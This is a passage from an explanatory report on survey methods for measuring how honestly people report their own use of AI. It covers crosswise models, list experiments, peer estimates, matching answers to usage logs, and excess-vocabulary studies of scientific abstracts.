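The crosswise model often produces more admissions than a direct question, which may mean that people answer it more honestly. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* lists studies in which the model gave significantly higher figures for plagiarism, tax evasion and xenophobia, among other subjects. But the figures could also be higher because some people misunderstood the instructions and in effect confessed to something they hadn't done.

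To tell these apart, researchers need to know what each person actually did. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, gave 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a chance to cheat at dice for a $2 bonus. Each person played one of two games. In one, players won if they said they had correctly predicted the roll, and they could lie about this without anyone knowing. An honest player would win one time in six, so the researchers could estimate how many people had cheated. In the other game, the researchers could observe whether each person cheated. They then asked people whether they had cheated, either directly or with one of three kinds of randomised response, including the crosswise model.

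None of the three did better overall than the direct question, and two didn't reduce misreporting at all. The crosswise model led more cheats to answer truthfully, but it also produced more false confessions, too many to ignore. A study that compared only the totals would have counted both changes as an improvement. The participants were anonymous strangers who risked nothing by admitting to cheating for $2, so employees who fear for their jobs might benefit more from the extra protection. Höglinger and Jann cite an older meta-analysis, mostly of face-to-face or paper surveys, which found that randomised response gave more valid answers on average, although its results varied widely. They describe newer findings from online surveys as less promising.

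Careless answers explain how false confessions can arise without anyone meaning to confess. Suppose that a share *c* of people tick "same" or "different" at random. On average, the crosswise estimate becomes

estimate = (1 − *c*)·*p* + *c* × 50%

Random answers pull a crosswise estimate towards 50%. If 5% of employees use AI and a tenth of respondents answer at random, the estimate is 9.5%, almost double the true figure. If 45% use AI, the estimate is 45.5%, which is close to correct. The crosswise model is therefore riskier for measuring something rare, such as pasting customer data into a banned tool, than for measuring ordinary AI use in an office where about half the staff use it. Random answers to a direct yes-or-no question have the same effect, but a direct question is simpler and probably produces fewer of them.

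An extended version of the crosswise model gives two groups harmless statements with opposite probabilities of being true, such as one in six and five in six, and checks whether the two groups' estimates agree. This can reveal some biases, but random answers pull both estimates towards 50% by the same amount, so they still agree. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2024) proposed two corrections and applied them to surveys of doping among elite athletes. One gives less weight to people who finish the survey unrealistically fast. The other adds a question whose correct answer the researchers know, and uses the wrong answers to estimate what share of people are answering at random. If that share is 10%, an estimate of 9.5% becomes (9.5 − 5) ÷ 0.9, or 5%.

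There is also evidence in favour of the crosswise model. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 university students about a sensitive road traffic behaviour and told some of them to answer so as to make themselves look good. The instruction badly distorted answers to the direct question but did not affect the crosswise estimate. The students also thought the crosswise question was more confidential and harder to fake. These are advantages if people want to hide something. But the instruction would also have no effect on people who answer at random, so resistance to faking doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

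List experiments can produce false positives too. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, examine this risk for both list experiments and randomised response. Random answers have much the same effect in both methods. In a list experiment, people who pick a number at random average two in the control group, where the options run from zero to four, and two and a half in the treatment group, where they run from zero to five. Their answers therefore count as if half of them had admitted to the sensitive item. But careless people who would give the same number whichever list they saw add nothing to the difference between the groups, so they pull the estimate towards zero.

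In Vietnam, about 35% of students would have had to pick numbers at random for random answers alone to turn a true share of 9.6% into an estimate of 23.7%. Nearly 6% of the group with the statement about past cheating should then have answered "five", but the published counts show that only 2.1% did. Random answering therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it could have added a few points.

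As with direct questions, asking about an invented tool can reveal careless answers. In a crosswise survey, everyone can answer a second pair of statements that includes the invented tool. In a list experiment, a third random group can see the invented tool in place of the real ones, but the experiment would need thousands of people to distinguish an estimate of 8% for the invented tool from zero.

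## Asking people about their peers

Researchers ask people whether they use AI, and then how much other people like them use it. An employee who won't admit to using a chatbot risks nothing by saying that most of her colleagues do. The peer question adds only a line or two to an ordinary survey, whereas a list experiment on AI use can need thousands of people.

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 students at a college use AI. If a representative sample of the students answer honestly, about 70% will say they use it. If the same students also guess what percentage of the 1,000 use it, and their guesses are right on average, the average guess will be 70% too. Both figures estimate the true share, so if they differ by more than chance can explain, at least one of them is wrong.

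Comparing people's answers about themselves with their answers about their peers works only if the respondents are a fair sample of the group they describe. For example, computer science students could correctly report that 95% of them use AI and that 70% of students at their college do. The two questions also have to cover the same tools, purposes and period.

### The University of Chicago surveys

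*Underreporting of AI use*, by Ling, Kale and Imas, draws on an anonymous survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in the winter of 2024–25. The sample covered all four years of study and a mix of humanities and science students, according to Imas in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). The students were asked whether they ever used AI, which systems they used and on how many days a week, and then answered similar questions about their peers.

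About 60% of students said they used AI, compared with about 90% for their peers. The median answer for peers was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for themselves was zero to one. This difference in days is less striking than it looks, because a median and a most common answer can differ widely even within one set of answers. With 40% of students saying they never use AI, "zero to one" would probably be the most common answer however much the rest used it.

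In a separate online survey, the researchers told 98 undergraduates about the gap and asked them to explain it, both through direct questions and in their own words. They analysed the written answers with topic modelling, which uses software to find themes from words that tend to occur together. Both kinds of answer mostly attributed the gap to students' reluctance to admit using AI. Respondents quoted by The Hechinger Report likened admitting it to admitting that you are "lazy" or can't do the coursework alone, and another mentioned fear of expulsion. But one thought that only a small portion of students relied on chatbots, and that this led others to assume that most did.

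Imas concludes that the true share is much closer to 90% than to 60%, but accepts that nobody can be sure without records of what students do on their computers. When pressed for a single figure, Imas chose 90%, citing seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops while walking through a lecture room.

### What the 90% counts

Accounts of the study describe the peer question differently. University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* says it asked how frequently "your peers" use AI, while Imas speaks of a "representative friend". According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of respondents believed that the average student used AI. The 60% can be compared with the average of students' guesses about the share of users, but not with the share who say "yes" about the average student, because anyone who thinks more than half of students use AI can reasonably say "yes".

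Suppose that 60% of students use AI and all of them admit it. Of every 100 respondents, 90 guess that 62% of students use AI and ten guess 42%. The average guess is right (0.90 × 62% + 0.10 × 42% = 60%). But the 90 respondents who guessed more than half would all say that the average student uses AI. The survey would show 60% for own use and 90% for peers, although nobody lied.

Asking for a percentage avoids this problem. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, did so at Middlebury College in Vermont during the same winter as the Chicago survey. On average, 474 students estimated that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, only 2.5 points more than the 62.0% who reported using it themselves at least a few times a month.

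However, that gap depends on what "regularly" means. In the full Middlebury sample, 82.7% of students had used AI at all that semester and 36.9% used it at least a few times a week. Students therefore underestimated their peers' use by about 18 points if "regularly" means any use, but overestimated it by about 28 points if it means at least a few times a week.

The same difficulty affects *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), which concludes that computing students underestimated how many of their peers used AI for homework. About 75% of students reported using it at least occasionally, and half guessed that at least 75% of their peers did, so the median guess was about right. Only 32% reported moderate or very frequent use, and if only that counts as use, most students guessed far too high.

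Even a gap of zero between people's reports of their own AI use and their estimates of their peers' use doesn't prove that they are honest. Students who hide their AI use from a survey may also hide it from their friends, whose estimates will then be too low as well.

### Why people may overestimate their peers

Researchers have often found that students overestimate how much others drink, take drugs or have casual sex. In a 1993 study summarised in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), Prentice and Miller asked 132 Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student felt. The students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. Another survey of 242 students, which also asked about friends and varied the order of the questions, found the same pattern. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where many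 people privately depart from a supposed norm and each thinks they are unusual.

AI use could create a similar illusion. Students in the rows behind can see a chatbot on a laptop, but others wouldn't notice that a student wrote an essay without AI. Imas's observation from the lecture room may be skewed in the same way, because a few screens showing ChatGPT are more memorable than many showing lecture notes.

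The University of Michigan found an even larger gap than Chicago did but interpreted it the other way, as students overestimating their peers' AI use. *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* reports that 20% of students said they always or usually used AI, while 74% believed their peers used it that often. The problem with asking about an average student can't easily explain this gap, because if only 20% of students used AI that often, a well-informed respondent would say that the typical student did not.

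Publishing an inflated peer estimate could also change behaviour. Contractor and Reyes cite a survey at Dartmouth College in which 39.9% of undergraduates felt they had to use AI on work outside class because so many of their peers did. Colleges once tried to reduce drinking by publicising figures that showed most students drank moderately. According to some public health officials, fewer students then reported heavy drinking. But this evidence comes from asking students directly, and those who have just learned that heavy drinking is unusual may be less willing to admit to it.

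### Why the two figures cannot settle it

As before, *p* is the true share, *r* the reported share and *s* the reporting rate. Let *g* be the average peer estimate and *e* its error. If no non-user claims to use AI, then

*r* = *p* × *s*

*g* = *p* + *e*

A survey gives *r* and *g*, which leaves two equations with three unknowns. If we take the Chicago figures as 60% and 90%, and treat the 90% as an average estimate, every row of the table fits them exactly.

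| True share (*p*) | Users who admit to using AI (*s*) | Error in peer estimates (*e*) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 30 points too high |
| 75% | 80% | 15 points too high |
| 90% | 67% | None |

Surveying more students would make both figures more precise but would not show which of them was biased. With 338 respondents, the 60% has a margin of error of about five points, so chance is already an unlikely explanation for the gap. The true share could lie outside the range in the table if some non-users claimed to use AI or if students underestimated their peers' use.

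The explanations from the 98 students are good evidence that AI use embarrasses students, which agrees with the interviews in which students described "AI shame", but they can't show how many students deny using AI in an anonymous survey. A student who wrongly believes that nearly everyone uses AI has to conclude that classmates who deny it are hiding something, so the students would probably have blamed shame even if the true share were 60%. They were also explaining other people's answers, and they could misjudge how many of their peers lie about using AI just as they could misjudge how many use it.

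Comparisons between uses of AI are also ambiguous. At Dartmouth, 66.4% of students said they frequently used AI to explain difficult concepts, and students thought 72.3% of their peers did. For drafting essays, the figures were 17.0% and 63.4%. The gap is about six points for the respectable use and 46 for the disreputable one. This pattern would appear if students hid their own use out of shame, but also if they exaggerated their peers' use.

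Surveys that asked students at similar colleges about their own AI use are probably better evidence of the true share at Chicago than the peer estimates. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), 87.5% of 273 students said they used AI, and at Middlebury 82.7% said they had used it that semester. These figures make a true share well above 60% plausible at Chicago, and they show that students at some colleges readily admit to using AI. However, students interested in AI may have been more likely to answer the Harvard survey, and colleges differ in their rules and their mix of subjects.

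People may also underreport their AI use because they misjudge their own habits. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people short tasks such as adding 27 and 56, with the option of using a chatbot. They used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for only 33%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. The experiment compared preferences with behaviour and did not test people's memory of past use. But it suggests that people can underestimate how often they use AI even when they are not ashamed of it, which could explain part of the Chicago gap in days per week.

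### When people report more use than their peers

Imas points out that the gap should reverse where people feel they ought to use AI. An employee whose manager promotes chatbots may falsely claim to use one, but has no reason to exaggerate colleagues' use. Reported own use would then be higher than estimated peer use. The Chicago study covered only students, so it did not test this.

A reversed gap could be hard to detect. In the earlier example of a company that expects all its staff to use AI, the reported share was 52.5% and the true share 50%. If colleagues estimated the true share correctly, the reversed gap would be only 2.5 points, because the users who stayed silent would offset half of the false claims.

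More exaggeration makes the gap visible. If half of workers use AI and all of them say so, but 40% of non-users also claim to use it, the reported share is 70% (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40), which is 20 points above an accurate peer estimate. But if people overestimate their colleagues' use by 15 points, as they might in an office where AI is often discussed, the gap shrinks to five points. A workplace survey without a reversed gap therefore doesn't rule out exaggeration.

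A clear reversed gap, where people report more AI use for themselves than for their peers, is stronger evidence than the kind of gap found at Chicago, because overestimating peers' use would hide it rather than produce it. The main alternative explanation is that people underestimate their colleagues' use, which is more likely where staff work from home and rarely see one another's screens.

### Better ways to ask

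Respondents may know whether particular friends use AI, so asking about those friends requires less guessing than asking about a crowd. A survey could ask students to think of the three classmates they last messaged and say how many use AI for coursework, with a "don't know" option. Respondents should not have to write down names, since that could expose a friend to punishment.

People's answers about their friends will usually miss some AI use. If 75% of students use AI and their friends are aware of four in five of those users, the estimate will be 60%. The estimate is a lower limit on actual use, provided that few people wrongly name a friend as a user and that the friends are typical of the group. Under those conditions, an estimate well above the share who admit to using AI themselves would be good evidence of concealment.

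People may also think better of their friends than of strangers. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), Americans thought that friends, relatives and close colleagues were substantially less likely than the general population to use chatbots to write messages. An OpenAI newsletter describes students at Cal Poly in California who trusted their own circle to use AI responsibly, but not everyone else. Estimates of friends' AI use are therefore likely to be lower than estimates for students in general, and the difference alone doesn't show which is more accurate.

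Paying for accurate guesses gives people a reason to think before answering. In *Are they just delegating?* (2026), Albers, Strauß and colleagues asked 236 teachers and students at German universities how often they used AI for six tasks, including writing, coding and translating, and how much of the work they left to it. Each group then predicted the other's answers. Students could earn up to €10 extra for accurate predictions, and teachers could earn up to €14 for a charity.

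Teachers and students both overestimated the other group's AI use. Their predictions missed the other group's average by about one point on a five-point frequency scale and by 26 points on a 100-point scale of how much AI contributed. These figures average the size of errors in both directions, so the typical overestimate was probably somewhat smaller. Teachers predicted very heavy use by students, while students assumed that teachers used AI about as much as they did themselves.

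The bonuses rewarded participants for predicting what the other group reported, whether or not those reports were true. If students hid some of their AI use, a teacher could have guessed their actual use correctly and still missed the bonus. But a teacher who suspected this had a financial reason to guess lower, and the guesses were still too high on average. This lends some support to the view that people overestimate others' AI use. It is weaker evidence about Chicago, because students see far more of one another's work than of their teachers'.

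The students assumed that teachers were like them, and *Blissful (A)Ignorance* also found that people who used chatbots more gave higher estimates for others, although the link was fairly weak. A peer question could therefore help uncover concealed use, since someone who denies using AI may reveal it by giving a high estimate for others. But the average estimate also depends partly on respondents' own habits, so a sample with too many heavy users will overstate both self-reported use and estimated use by peers.

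Researchers could learn more by asking students to predict both what share of students will say in the survey that they use AI and what share actually do. The survey reveals the first share, so researchers can pay students for predicting it accurately. Suppose that students predict 75% and 90%, and 60% then say that they use AI, so the first prediction was 15 points too high. If the second is too high by the same amount, the true share is about 75%. That assumption could be wrong, but it is weaker than assuming that the peer estimates contain no error.

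A direct check requires usage logs from the same population. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, likewise focuses on studies that can compare each person's answers with an independent benchmark. If logs from a representative group of Chicago students showed that 75% used AI, that would mean peer estimates there were 15 points too high and about four in five users admitted their use. The group would have to be representative in its AI use as well as in its year and subject, which is difficult to ensure because students who hide their use have the most reason to withhold their logs.

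## Comparing what people say with usage logs

A usage log is a record that an AI tool, browser or device makes while someone uses it, so it doesn't depend on that person's memory or honesty. Researchers can match logs to survey answers from the same people to identify who used AI but denied it, and who claimed to use it but didn't. List experiments and peer questions can't identify either group. But every kind of log leaves out some AI use, and a researcher who treats a log as complete can misjudge both the reporting rate and the false-claim rate.

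### What each kind of log leaves out

| Kind of log | Whose use it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's own records | That company's users | Rival products, and people who use no AI |
| Employer or university accounts | Everyone with an account, including those who never use it | Personal accounts and phones |
| Browser or device tracking | People who agree to install the software | Other devices, and often AI inside other software |
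| Donated chat histories | Established users who agree to share them | Deleted chats, and products the donor doesn't share |

AI companies can compare survey answers with behaviour without asking users for their chat histories. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a pop-up on ChatGPT's website offered users a short survey, and the researchers linked each person's answers to their internal identifier. The pop-up did not appear in the phone app, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only there. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) points out that company records also contain little about what people do outside the chatbot.

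Universities and employers know which account holders never use a tool, so their logs can be used to study non-users too. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) analyses logs covering 77,543 enrolled students. However, an institution usually logs only its own tool. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) describes a large online coding course that offered students a chatbot. Its researchers could not tell from the logs whether students also used public ChatGPT. They had to rely on another survey, in which 2% said they did, even though logs are supposed to check this kind of self-report.

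Browser tracking covers many websites but may not show who was using the computer. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* uses browsing data that the research company Comscore collects by household. If a parent truthfully denies using AI but a teenager uses ChatGPT on the family computer, a researcher who matched the parent's answer to the household's log would wrongly count the answer as a false denial. Tracking is also often limited to one device. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people used a Chrome tracking extension on their personal computers for two weeks. The extension would not have recorded a question typed into a phone.

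Donated histories contain the most detail, but they come from an unusual group. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part. Comparing their answers with their histories could show how accurately regular users describe their habits, but not how many non-users claim to use AI.

### Matching answers to logs

The researcher first fixes a definition and a period, such as any use of generative AI for work in the last four weeks. The researcher then asks the survey question, preferably before mentioning logs, because people who expect a check may answer more honestly. Finally, the researcher asks permission to match each person's answer to a log of the same period.

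Suppose that 1,000 employees agree, that half of them use AI, and that the log is complete:

| | Log shows AI use | Log shows no AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" | 400 | 10 |
| Says "no" | 100 | 490 |

Dividing the "yes" answers in each column by the column's total gives the reporting rate, *s* = 400 ÷ 500 = 80%, and the false-claim rate, *f* = 10 ÷ 500 = 2%. With 500 users, *s* has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If only 100 employees had agreed and half of them used AI, the margin would be about 11 points.

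Now suppose that the log covers only company accounts, and that 200 of the 500 users have only personal ones. These 200 are more secretive, so 65% of them say that they use AI, compared with 90% of the 300 who use company accounts. Everyone gives the same answers as before, but the table changes:

| | Log shows AI use | Log shows no AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" | 270 | 140 |
| Says "no" | 30 | 560 |

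The reporting rate appears to be 90% (270 ÷ 300) and the false-claim rate 20% (140 ÷ 700). The researcher would conclude that few users hide their AI use and that many non-users falsely claim to use AI, when the truth is closer to the opposite. If both groups of users had reported at the same rate of 80%, the estimate of *s* would have been right, but *f* would still have appeared to be 24%. Correcting the survey with the faulty rates of 90% and 20% would give an adoption rate of 30%, the same as the share of employees who appear in the log.

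Asking employees only whether they used their *company* account in the last four weeks avoids this problem, because the answers and the log then cover the same thing. The resulting rates apply only to company accounts, though, and people may be less willing to admit to using personal ones.

Logs can also overstate AI use. If the log in the first example wrongly marked 50 of the non-users as users, perhaps because their software ran an AI feature they hadn't asked for, the apparent reporting rate would fall from 80% to 73%. Workplace leaderboards can also inflate logged use by encouraging pointless prompts. When Sehgal and colleagues compared ChatGPT histories with records of studies completed on Prolific, they found 12,564 submissions during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. They then used a language model to classify the messages, and only 7,100 of these submissions involved help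 with the study. A log that recorded only the time of each message would have overstated AI help by 77%.

People who refuse to share their logs can distort the result even more. In the first example, if three quarters of the users who admit to using AI shared their logs but only a quarter of those who deny it did, the researcher would see 300 honest users and 25 dishonest ones, and the reporting rate would appear to be 92%.

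Sehgal and colleagues could partly check for this kind of bias. In an earlier study, 767 of 2,884 eligible people had donated their ChatGPT histories. The researchers later asked those 767 for their Prolific records, and 425 sent them. Those who declined had used ChatGPT about as often as those who agreed, roughly one conversation every four days. The researchers could not make this comparison for the 2,117 people who never donated a history.

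### People who deny AI use minutes later

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared logs with answers from a single short survey. In the summer of 2025, they paid people to answer questions about drones and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. At the end, they asked participants whether they had used AI to help fill in the survey, and promised that the answer would not affect pay.

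Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if someone had copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, or had pasted text at least once for every open-ended question. Their percentages imply the following results for the 49 people who took the basic version through Amazon Mechanical Turk:

| | Log suggests AI use | Log does not suggest AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" | 17 | 2 |
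| Says "no" | 22 | 8 |

Taken at face value, *s* is 44% (17 ÷ 39) and *f* is 20% (2 ÷ 10). Forgetting probably explains few of the 22 denials, because people were asked about something they had done a few minutes earlier, but carelessness might explain many. About 41% of these participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together, and people who tick "yes" or "no" at random will deny about half of their AI use. The log isn't conclusive either, since someone who wrote every answer in a separate document and pasted it in would look like an AI user. The false-claim rate, *f*, is especially uncertain because it depends on only ten people.

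The results from Prolific are less affected by such problems, but they include very few AI users. All 150 people who took one of three versions of the survey there said they hadn't used AI, while the log suggested that five of them had. Those five may well have hidden their use, but they are too few to give a useful reporting rate.

### Shared phones in Sierra Leone

Survey answers and logs can also differ when everyone tells the truth. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone who could send questions to an AI chatbot through WhatsApp. The log contained 40,350 questions over 17 months. In a survey of one group of these teachers, 77.4% said they consulted the chatbot for information about teaching, but the log showed that only 53% used it on at least one day in 30, on average.

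The two figures measure different things, so the 24-point gap doesn't necessarily mean that teachers exaggerated. A teacher who consulted the chatbot once a term could truthfully say "yes" and still have used it on fewer than one day in 30. The median teacher in the whole study used it on about one day a month, so many teachers were close to that threshold.

The researchers matched 109 of the 146 teachers in the final survey (75%) to the chatbot's records. If a match meant that a teacher had sent at least one question after training, as the study's definition of a user suggests, then about as many teachers had used the chatbot as said they had, and hardly anyone may have exaggerated.

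In the same survey, 40% of teachers said they had shared their phones so that other teachers could use the chatbot. A teacher who borrowed a phone would have no logged use, and the log would overstate the owner's use. Suppose that 50 of 100 teachers use their own accounts, ten others borrow a colleague's phone, and everyone answers honestly. The log would show 50 non-users, and the ten borrowers among them would seem to have falsely claimed use, so *f* would appear to be 20% when it is actually zero. The same can happen in an office where several people share one subscription. Asking respondents whose account or device they used would identify most of these cases.

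### What people think they use AI for

Even people who readily admit to using AI may describe their use inaccurately. *LLMs as Oracles* studied 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and found that only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. Participants first ranked the roles they gave the chatbot, choosing from eight. In four of these roles, the chatbot supplies a judgement, for example by deciding what someone should do. In the other four, it helps people think for themselves, for example by listing their options.

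The participants then uploaded their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to none. In a test on 219 messages, its labels matched one human expert's 72% of the time and another's 74%.

When people listed a "help me think" role among their top three, it was among the bottom three in their usage data 40% of the time. For roles in which the chatbot supplies a judgement, this happened 12% of the time.

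The 40% is close to chance, since someone who ranked eight roles at random would pick one of the bottom three 37.5% of the time. The "help me think" roles were also rarer in the data, so random ranking would get them wrong more often than the others. The difference between 40% and 12% could therefore arise without any tendency to give flattering answers.

Comparing in the other direction gives better evidence of such a tendency. When a role that supplies a judgement really was among a person's top three, that person ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for "help me think" roles. If people had ranked roles at random, they would have missed common roles of both kinds equally often, so they do seem to have favoured the more respectable ones.

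Deliberate concealment doesn't fit the rest of the evidence well, although embarrassment would produce this pattern. After seeing the analysis of their own messages, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I did not realize how much I guess I rely on the AI". Forgetting old chats is not the main cause, because the results were similar when the researchers used only the last six months, the period people had been asked about.

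Some of the disagreement may come from the categories. Asking a chatbot to plan your evening counts as asking it to decide, and asking for several ways to spend the evening counts as asking for help, but many people would call both "getting ideas". Almost all the participants accepted the analysis as accurate, which suggests the mismatch wasn't large, although people may be reluctant to dispute charts based on their own messages. The most likely explanation is that people don't keep track of how they phrase their requests and assume they ask the way they would like to.

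### Why chat logs and worker surveys disagree

Some researchers compare the overall results of a survey with logs from different people. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked US workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they used generative AI for. They calculated the share of AI use that went to each of 332 kinds of task and compared these shares with published data on chats from three AI companies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares in two sources rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

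| Sources compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Worker survey and OpenAI chats | 0.11 |
| Worker survey and Anthropic chats | 0.34 |
| Worker survey and Microsoft chats | 0.10 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic chats | 0.38 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft chats | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft chats | 0.08 |

The survey correlates poorly with the chats, but the three sets of chats also correlate poorly with one another, and none of them depends on people reporting their AI use honestly. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that workers misreport their use.

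Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how software sorts chats into tasks. The task list comes from a US database of occupations, which often describes work by its purpose. A lawyer who uses AI to polish a contract would probably report in the survey that AI helps with preparing legal documents. Software that classifies the chat without knowing the user's occupation may label it as editing. Editing makes up 15.1% of the OpenAI chats but only 0.1% of AI use in the survey, partly because the database lists editing as a task only for occupations held by 2.4% of workers.

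Chats and surveys also count different things. In a simplified form of the equation that Bick and colleagues use,

chats about a task = amount of that work × share done with AI × chats needed each time

Suppose workers fix code and translate letters equally often, and use AI half the time for each. If fixing code takes nine messages and translating a letter takes one, a log that counts messages will show that 90% of AI use is for code. A survey that asks how often workers use AI for each task will show equal use, and both results will be correct.

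The survey and the chat logs also cover different people. The OpenAI and Anthropic chats exclude employer accounts, and an AI company's users may do different work from the average worker. Grouping the tasks into nine broad categories raises the survey's correlation to 0.58 with the OpenAI chats and 0.56 with the Anthropic chats, but only to 0.20 with the Microsoft chats, so fine distinctions between tasks explain only part of the disagreement. To learn how honestly people report their AI use, researchers need survey answers and logs from the same people, sorted into the same categories.

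### Telling concealment from forgetting

When someone's log shows AI use that they denied, they may have hidden it or forgotten it. People's memory of how much they use other technologies is known to be unreliable. *GESIS Surf* (2026), a paper on software for recording web browsing, cites a 2021 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* that found only a moderate correlation between self-reported and logged use of digital media.

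People may also use AI so unthinkingly that they don't remember it later. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues that compared preferences with behaviour, only 2.3% of people on average said they would choose AI for five of the simplest tasks, such as naming the colour that black and white make. Among people who actually did these tasks, between 21% and 54% used it. People can fail to notice changes in their habits too. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), about half of the software developers surveyed said AI had not changed how often they switched between programs. But in the logs, AI users returned to their coding software slightly more often over time, while non-users returned slightly less often.

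Sehgal and colleagues found that 11.3% of people admitted ever having AI help with a Prolific study, while logs showed such help for 68% of regular ChatGPT users. Forgetting probably explains much of this gap. Only 1% of submissions involved AI help, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. The remaining workers who had used AI did so about ten times each, on average, over a period in which a typical worker completed well over a thousand studies. The list experiment also raised the share admitting AI help by only three points, and it would probably have raised it more if most people were hiding their use. Part of the gap, though, exists only because the second group used ChatGPT more heavily.

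A more direct test would vary who asks the question. People who hide their AI use should report more of it to an outside researcher than to their employer, while people who have forgotten it should give both the same answer. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI use, but an employer and a university could run one together.

Suppose that logs show 2,000 employees using AI in the last four weeks, half of them often and half rarely. A random half of each group receives the question from the human resources department, and the other half receives it from the university. The invented figures below show the share who say that they used AI:

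| Logged use in the last four weeks | University asks | Human resources asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days or more | 96% | 76% |
| One or two days | 70% | 50% |

The reporting rate is 20 points lower in both rows when the employer asks, which suggests that people conceal their use from their employer. The rate is also 26 points lower among rare users than frequent ones, whoever asks. This suggests forgetting, since an occasional chat is easier to forget than a daily habit. With 500 people in each cell, the 20-point differences have margins of error of about four to six points.

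The 20 points are a minimum estimate of concealment, because some people will hide their AI use from the university too. The university should do the matching itself, so that employees can trust it not to pass on their answers.

Researchers can also use differences in AI rules to test for concealment. If a company lifts a ban on AI and its employees' reporting rate rises, some of them were probably hiding their use before. But a ban can also make people use AI less often, and rare use is easier to forget, so researchers should compare employees with similar amounts of logged use. A ban may also push people on to personal accounts that the company's log doesn't cover. The employees still in the log would then be the least secretive, and the reporting rate under the ban would look too high.

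Researchers can test for forgetting by giving a random half of respondents a reminder, such as a request to look through their recent chats before answering. The reminder should help people who have forgotten their AI use more than people who are hiding it. The request should come from someone the respondents trust and make clear that nobody else will see the chats. Otherwise, some people may admit to using AI only because they think they are about to be caught.

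## Finding traces of AI in texts and exam results

Researchers can study published papers, news articles and the marks that universities already hold without asking anyone to share a usage log. In texts, they look for traces of AI by counting words that chatbots use more often than people do, by modelling a whole body of text as a mixture of human and AI writing, or by classifying each document separately. All three methods miss AI use that doesn't affect the wording, so a scientist who has a chatbot write the analysis code but writes the paper alone will look like a non-user.

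### Counting words that became too common

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the word "delves" quickly became more common in biomedical abstracts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, used each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual frequency. "Delves" was 28 times as common as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential", which was already a common word, was 4.5 percentage points higher than predicted.

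Vocabulary also changes for reasons other than AI. The COVID-19 pandemic brought many new words into medical papers, but almost all of them, such as "remdesivir", described the papers' subjects. The words that spread in 2024 were nearly all stylistic, mostly verbs and adjectives, so a new research topic would not explain their spread.

Suppose that 10% of abstracts would have contained "notably" if AI didn't exist, but 16% do. Chatbots then probably wrote or edited at least 6% of abstracts. The true share could be much higher, because chatbots edit many abstracts without adding "notably". Researchers can raise this minimum by counting abstracts that contain any of a long list of such words. The published version of *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) found that AI had processed at least 13.5%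 of abstracts in 2024.

That figure is now out of date. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined the full text of about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They also improved the formula. In the example, 10% of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "notably" anyway, so only the other 90% could show an increase:

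AI-assisted share ≥ (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

This raises the minimum from 6% to 6.7%. The increase can be larger for a real word. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, so the minimum share of abstracts written with AI help rises from 17% to 25% (0.17 ÷ 0.67). If nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one word from a list, the minimum comes close to the true share. Using such lists, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of papers from 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing, and 89% of those from December.

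A paper counts towards the 89% even if a chatbot polished only one paragraph. The researchers found signs of AI in 68% of random passages (up to 255 words) from discussion sections, but in only 32% of those from methods sections.

### Treating a body of text as a mixture

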